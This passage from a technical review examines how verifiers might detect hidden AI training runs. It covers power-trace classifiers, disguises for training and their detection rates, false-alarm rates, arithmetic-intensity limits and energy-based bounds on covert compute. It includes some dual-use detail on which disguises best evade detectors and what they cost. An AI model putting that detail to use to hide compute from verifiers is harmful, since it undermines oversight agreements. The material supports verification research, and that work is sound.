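All the power data came from a simulation. Its training part uses published measurements of real clusters, but Kimpson and colleagues had no existing model of inference power, so they built their own, which they haven't compared with a real service. In their simulated server, prompts arrive at random about every 12 seconds and take a tenth of a second each, so prefill takes up less than 1% of the time, compared with about 42% on DeepSeek's machines. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that a pool of prefill machines or a large offline job might also have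 a regular rhythm.

They also simulated five loads that had a training-like rhythm but did not train a model, including an inference service that received requests in regular bursts. Three other detectors classed at least 97% of recordings of each load as training. Two of these detectors combined the tracker's score with other measures, and the third used the shape of the power trace.

This method depends almost not at all on arithmetic intensity. The rhythm appears because thousands of chips pause at the same moment. It would appear whether they were compute-bound or memory-bound before the pause, as long as they drew much more power while working than while waiting. On a single A100, which has no other chips to wait for, the training rhythm changed the power draw by only about 0.4%.

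### Detection of disguised training

All four studies also tested cases where the operator tries to hide training. The table gives results for types of disguise the detector was not trained on.

| Study | Kinds of disguise | Usual detection | Hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 20 | 92% on average | 43% |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 4 | At least 99% for three of them | 48 to 88%, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
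| Kimpson | 5 | At least 99.9% | At least 99.9% |
| Kimpson and colleagues | 8 | At least 95% of five-minute recordings in 43 of 46 settings | 27% of recordings, but 87% of runs within a day |

The differences between the rows partly reflect how hard the researchers tried to beat their own detectors. Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari designed new disguises for training and then refitted the classifier to include them. After refitting, it caught every disguise it had examples of. In the last round, they designed the disguises with full knowledge of the previous classifier, and up to 94% of the disguised training escaped it. A classifier refitted to other disguises from the same round caught 43 to 87%. Kimpson did not adapt the disguises to the detector or include the type that had been hardest for the earlier classifiers.

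For Rahman and Tajdari, as for Gargiulo and Kulp, the hardest type of training to detect was a form of fine-tuning that changes only a small part of the model, which makes the update very short. Gargiulo and Kulp detected most of these cases by adding a rule that searches a recording for one brief, deep dip in power, so the low-intensity phase was the best remaining evidence for this type of training. The rule also added some false alarms on recordings that had not been used to set it.

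Larger jobs were harder to hide. Rahman and Tajdari caught at least 99.6% of disguised training spread over several GPUs in one machine, where traffic between chips gives the classifier additional evidence. They tested no more than eight GPUs. They also measured a desktop computer's power with a smart plug and found that some disguises made the components outside the GPU draw 180 to 230 watts, compared with 68 to 80 for ordinary AI and scientific work. The GPU's own readings don't include that power.

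Disguising training also makes it less efficient. Gargiulo and Kulp's disguises slowed training by between 28 and 69% on the four models for which they report the slowdown. The disguise that worked best against Kimpson and colleagues' tracker didn't slow the chips, but with it a small test model needed 93% more compute to learn as much.

### How often a flag would be right

Accuracy figures from a balanced test can mislead a verifier, because training may be rare among the chips it monitors. Rahman and Tajdari report that when their classifier labeled a window as training, it was right 97% of the time, but more than half of their test windows came from training.

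Suppose a verifier monitors 10,000 windows, of which 1% are hidden training. At Rahman and Tajdari's rates, the classifier flags 99 of the 100 training windows. It also flags 303 (3.06%) of the other 9,900. About one in four of the 402 flags is therefore correct.

| Share of windows that are training | Correct flags per 10,000 windows | False flags per 10,000 windows | Share of flags that are right |
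|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,945 | 153 | 97% |
| 10% | 989 | 275 | 78% |
| 1% | 99 | 303 | 25% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 306 | 3% |

An honest operator's chip produces 2,880 windows of 30 seconds in a day, and the classifier would wrongly flag about 88 of them. A verifier can't investigate every flag, but it can wait for evidence to build up. Kimpson and colleagues combined the scores from a day of five-minute recordings and got 3 false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a main training run. They detected 87% of the runs that used the most effective disguise. If one data centre in a hundred were hiding such a run, about 85% of the alarms after a day would be correct.

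Monitoring a chip for longer helps only if the classifier's errors are scattered randomly across windows. If it flags a random 3% of inference windows, a chip running inference is rarely flagged and a training chip stands out within minutes. But the same 3% could come from a few kinds of inference that the classifier flags nearly every time, as the refitted version of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier did with prefill. A chip that only processes prompts would then be flagged as often as one that was training, and another day of monitoring would strengthen the verifier's mistaken belief that the chip was training.

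## Does anything force training to be compute-bound?

Classifiers recognise ordinary training because companies usually train in similar ways, but an operator who wants to hide a run can change its methods. A verifier therefore needs to know whether high arithmetic intensity in training is just a habit, expensive to avoid, or unavoidable.

Pretraining is usually compute-bound, but most of the chips in a reinforcement learning run may be decoding, and fine-tuning on very small batches can have an average arithmetic intensity below the machine balance. A large pretraining run could also have a low arithmetic intensity only if the mathematics of learning allows it and the price is acceptable.

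### The theoretical limit is a ceiling

Multiplying two large matrices requires a chip to move some minimum amount of data. *Red-blue pebbling revisited* (2019) traces estimates of this minimum back to Hong and Kung, and Smith, Lowery and colleagues (2017), in *A Tight I/O Lower Bound for Matrix Multiplication*, worked out its leading term exactly. Suppose a chip's fast memory holds M numbers, and it multiplies an m × k matrix by a k × n matrix in the ordinary way. The number of reads from main memory is at least:

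2mnk/√M − 2M

The proof has four steps:

1. Each multiply-add uses one number from each of three matrices, the two inputs and the output. A geometric inequality shows that with x, y and z numbers from the three matrices, a chip can do at most √(xyz) different multiply-adds.
2. Divide the job into stretches of R reads each. During one stretch, the chip can use at most M + R numbers, the M already in fast memory and the R it reads.
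3. It can do the most work when those numbers come equally from the three matrices, which allows ((M + R)/3)^(3/2) multiply-adds.
4. Setting R = 2M gives M^(3/2) multiply-adds for every 2M reads, or √M/2 per read. The whole job has mnk multiply-adds, which gives the formula above.

A multiply-add is two operations, so the intensity of a very large multiplication cannot exceed about √M/b FLOP per byte, where M is the number of values that fit in on-chip memory and b is the number of bytes per value. If an H100 could use all 34 megabytes of memory in its processor blocks as a single pool, its limit with 16-bit numbers would be roughly 2,000 FLOP per byte, about seven times its machine balance. With room for only one 1,024 × 1,024 tile, the limit is 512, which matches the figure in How To Scale Your Model.

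The theorem gives the least data that a multiplication can move, and therefore its highest possible arithmetic intensity. It sets no minimum intensity, because a program can always move more data than it needs to, as decode for a single user does.

### What learning needs

In gradient descent, the usual way of training a model, the gradient for a weight matrix is G = E Xᵀ. This is a sum over tokens, where each token contributes the outer product of its columns in E and X. The chip can add these contributions a thousand at a time or one at a time and get the same total apart from rounding, so the calculation doesn't require many tokens to share a read of the weights.

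Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025), in *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, found that models can learn well even when the program updates their weights after very little text. They tested batches of 1 to 4,096 sequences. A model with 30 million weights learned best from the smallest batches with all four optimisers. They attribute earlier reports of instability partly to Adam's running averages, which cover too little text when batches are small unless the program lengthens them. A model with 1.3 billion weights did better with Adam and one sequence at a time than with a standard batch of 512, although they hadn't tuned the standard setup for that model.

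These results show that small batches can work, but not that low-intensity pretraining is practical. In the 30-million-weight experiments, one sequence was 512 tokens, enough to make the H200's weight multiplications compute-bound. Only the frequent updates would lower the average intensity. Marek and colleagues advise using at least several hundred tokens per chip so that the chip spends more time calculating than moving data.

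### Training without a backward pass

Evolution strategies are a family of methods that train a model without the backward pass that gradient descent requires. The program makes many slightly altered copies of the model, runs each copy forwards, and scores its answers. It then moves the weights towards the alterations that scored well.

In the simplest version of evolution strategies, every copy of the model has its own full set of weights, so the chip can't use one read of the weights for several copies, and arithmetic intensity is low. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by building each alteration to the weights from two thin matrices. For an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix, the smallest such alteration takes 16,384 numbers to store, while a full copy takes 67 million. All the copies share the original weights, and the chip adds each copy's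 alteration separately. The method ran at up to 91% of the speed of pure batch inference, so its arithmetic intensity is probably close to that of batch inference.

Sarkar and colleagues found the method competitive with a standard form of reinforcement learning at improving a model's reasoning. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) also fine-tuned all the weights of billion-weight language models without a backward pass. The evidence on pretraining is much weaker. Sarkar and colleagues pretrained a recurrent model, which differs in design from today's large language models, using up to about a million altered copies per update. It slightly outperformed a conventional model trained by plain gradient descent, but this doesn't show that the method could produce a competitive large model.

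Large pretraining runs therefore need a backward pass in practice, but not all training does. Every training method has to change the weights, but this doesn't help a verifier much, because it can take little memory traffic. Writing 70 billion new 16-bit weights takes an H200 29 milliseconds at full memory bandwidth, and a run with large batches does it rarely.

### The price of low intensity

Under the roofline model, training is slower with few tokens per pass. At 16 bits, the H200's machine balance is 206 FLOP per byte, and the weight multiplications have an intensity of about one FLOP per byte for each token in the pass. With 41 tokens, the chip can reach at most a fifth of its peak speed, so the same run needs about five times the chip time.

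Memory traffic is a third higher if the program adds up gradients from several passes in main memory, because it has to read and write the running total each time. The last column of the table includes this extra traffic, and both columns leave out the optimiser update.

| Tokens per pass | Share of peak speed | Chip time, compared with a compute-bound run | Chip time with the gradient total in main memory |
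|---|---|---|---|
| 206 | 100% | 1 | 1.3 |
| 103 | 50% | 2 | 2.7 |
| 41 | 20% | 5 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 5% | 21 | 27 |
| 1 | 0.5% | 206 | 275 |

Running Adam after every 41 tokens would raise the total to about 28 times. The multiple also depends on the chip. On an H100, which has slower memory, 41 tokens per pass would take about 7 times the chip time before counting the gradient total. The multiple would be lower on a chip designed for decode, which has much more bandwidth per unit of arithmetic.

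These multiples apply to a run whose chips would otherwise calculate at peak speed all the time, but real runs spend part of each step waiting. Suppose a run spends 60% of its time on multiplications and 40% waiting for the network. If the multiplications take five times as long, the whole run takes 3.4 times as long.

### Who would pay it

For the largest runs, a fivefold slowdown would be a serious obstacle. Rahman and Tajdari mention a US executive order, in effect from October 2023 to January 2025, that required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. At peak 16-bit speed, 10,000 H200s would take 117 days to do that many. At a fifth of peak they would take 585 days, and a company racing its competitors could hardly accept that delay. It would probably choose a disguise that slows training less, such as those Gargiulo and Kulp tested, which slowed it by 28 to 69%.

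Extra chip-hours matter less for small jobs. The Cantonese language model project used 327 chip-hours for all its training before reinforcement learning. Five times as much would be 1,635 chip-hours, less than a day on 70 chips. A government might also accept the extra chip-hours if an agreement had left many of its chips without permitted work, because the main expense would be electricity.

An operator may not need to go as low as 41 tokens. The earlier example server that mixed prompts with 500-token answers had an average arithmetic intensity almost exactly equal to its machine balance. Training at the machine balance takes no extra chip time in theory, and about a third more if the gradient total is in main memory. The extra chip time needed to hide training therefore depends on the kind of inference the operator has declared. It is high if the declared work is decoding in small batches,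 and close to zero if it is processing prompts.

The monitored ratio also includes any memory traffic unrelated to the main job, so it may not match the intensity of the training itself.

### Does training use three times the energy?

Rahman and Tajdari argue that energy is a more basic constraint. Training does three times the arithmetic of inference for the same number of tokens, so they say it uses three times the energy. An operator could move the energy use around or train less, but couldn't remove the difference without giving up weight updates.

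The argument is based only on arithmetic, but chips also use energy to move data. For the A100, *TokenJoule* (Karfakis, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses values of 0.70 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per 16-bit matrix operation and about 105 picojoules per byte moved from main memory. Moving one byte therefore takes about as much energy as 150 operations.

The table uses these figures to estimate energy per weight for each token. It leaves out attention, on-chip memory and the power a chip draws even when idle, and assumes one Adam update for every 4,096 training tokens.

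| Work | Arithmetic (pJ) | Main memory (pJ) | Total (pJ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode, 1 request | 1.4 | 209.8 | 211 |
| Decode, 32 requests | 1.4 | 6.6 | 8.0 |
| Decode, 128 requests | 1.4 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| Prefill, 4,096 tokens | 1.4 | 0.05 | 1.5 |
| Training, 4,096 tokens | 4.2 | 0.9 | 5.1 |

Training uses about 3.5 times as much energy per token as prefill, so the argument holds when the inference is also compute-bound. But decoding for a single user uses about 40 times as much energy per token as training. The two use equal energy per token when decode serves about 57 requests at once, and the key-value cache, which the table leaves out, would raise that number.

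The energy used per inference token also varies. *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) measured about 1.72 joules for each generated token in its setup, with prefill adding almost nothing. According to *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026), longer answers alone can lower the average because they spread each request's fixed energy use over more tokens.

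*The Token-Energy Law of LLM Decode* (Niu, Sencer and colleagues, 2026) predicts the energy per output token from four parts: a constant, the bytes of weights divided by the number of requests, the bytes of cache for each request, and the decoding time per token. After the formula was fitted to each model and machine, its predictions for new batch sizes and context lengths were within 3.73% of the measurements. It covers only dense models that read their whole cache, and a verifier would need to know the batch size, context length and speed to use it.

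Even with a perfect formula, a verifier would still need the token count. A reading of a million joules could come from some number of prompt tokens or from about a third as many training tokens. The operator could declare a token count, but the verifier would then have to check that the chips processed those tokens. Evolution strategies are a further exception, since they change the weights without the backward pass that makes training use more energy per token.

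### How much computation could a power meter miss?

Energy might still limit how much undeclared work a chip can do, whatever kind of work it is. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, estimate that limit. They assume that the verifier has a trustworthy power meter and that the declared work really ran. The energy the meter records is then:

(declared operations × energy per declared operation) + (hidden operations × energy per hidden operation) + overhead

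The verifier sees only the total and must accept any reading that an honest run could produce, so uncertainty about the other terms leaves room for hidden work. On an A100, the energy per operation ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules, depending mostly on the number format but also on the values in the matrices. If the verifier knows that the declared work used 16-bit numbers, the range narrows to 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules. Overhead varied by about 41 watts after an allowance for meter error.

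Kimpson and colleagues express the result as a share of the operations the chip could have done in the declared format over the whole period. Each row of the table adds a condition to those above it.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Most hidden computation the meter can't rule out |
|---|---|
| The power reading and the number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| It also re-runs the declared work under the same conditions | 0.34 |
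| Hidden work uses at least as much energy per operation as a real language-model layer they tested | 0.071 |
| The chip never returns to its lowest idle state | 0.059 |

The first figure can exceed 1 because hidden 8-bit work runs twice as fast as declared 16-bit work. It is a worst case that sets every uncertainty to its extreme, and there may be no real schedule that reaches all those extremes at once. In a direct test, runs with hidden work worth 0.41 of the chip's capacity matched the energy of honest runs. The true worst case therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16 when the verifier has only the meter and the number format.

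To reach the most restrictive limit, 0.059, the verifier must re-run the declared work and know the chip's clock speed, because a slower clock and lower voltage reduce the energy per operation. Kimpson and colleagues say no current method can establish the clock speed, and without it the limit stays at about 1 even if the verifier re-runs the work. The figures come from one type of GPU and its own energy counter, not an outside meter. If the 0.059 limit did carry over to a facility with 10,000 A100s, which Kimpson and colleagues haven't shown, it would still leave room for the full-time work of 590 chips.

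They also took the energy range for declared work from compute-bound multiplications, where the location of the data changed the energy per operation by only 4%. They expect a larger effect in memory-bound work. With the A100 figures from Karfakis and colleagues, arithmetic and main memory together use about 1 picojoule per operation at 400 FLOP per byte and 53 picojoules at 2 FLOP per byte. Estimates from a power meter could therefore be even more uncertain for a service that decodes in batches of unknown size.

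### Honest inference is moving towards training

Operators lose money by training at low intensity, but they save money by running inference at high intensity. In the energy table, serving 128 requests at a time instead of 32 cuts the energy per token by more than 60%. Providers have their own reasons to use speculative decoding, which also raises arithmetic intensity.

Better chips can give providers a reason to enlarge their batches further. Karfakis and colleagues modelled DeepSeek-V3 decoding on 144 A100s, with a minimum speed for each user. Doubling the chips' arithmetic speed or memory bandwidth saved no more than 6% of the energy per token if the operator kept the same settings. If the operator could change the settings, doubling arithmetic speed saved 31% and doubling memory bandwidth saved 26%. Faster arithmetic let the service decode larger batches without slowing users down. These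 are predictions for hypothetical chips.

Missed training and false alarms therefore change differently over time. An operator who hides training by lowering its intensity adds overhead to every operation, which limits how much it can hide. Honest providers raise the intensity of inference for ordinary commercial reasons, and each improvement makes a high reading weaker evidence of training. A verifier could raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but operators could then train just below it with little overhead.

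### The case for measuring it anyway

The best argument for keeping arithmetic intensity is that it makes other measurements harder to evade. Low-intensity training uses more energy because it moves more data. With the A100 figures, training with 41 tokens per pass uses about 20 picojoules per weight for each token. That is four times as much as ordinary training, or nearly five times if the gradient total is kept in main memory. If a power meter limits the energy available for hidden work, an operator who lowers the intensity this far can do only a quarter or a fifth as much training.

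A trustworthy measurement of intensity would also make a power reading more informative. Kimpson and colleagues write that a verifier would need to observe, among other things, where the data is located, since this affects the energy per operation. Arithmetic intensity measures how much of the data comes from main memory. A verifier who knew that a declared decode service ran at 50 FLOP per byte could expect roughly 2.8 picojoules per operation for arithmetic and main memory, rather than anything between 1 and 53. The verifier would still need to know the number format and clock speed.

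Rahman and Tajdari make a similar case for monitoring chips, clusters and whole buildings together, since an operator would have to disguise the job at every layer, and each disguise would add overhead. The overhead adds up only if the disguises are separate. Slowing a job down, for example, could change its power draw and its network traffic at the same time. Intensity and energy are a better pair in this respect, because lowering the intensity of a training run raises the energy it needs. But operations and bytes are measured on the operator's own chips, so the combination works only if the verifier can protect those readings from tampering.
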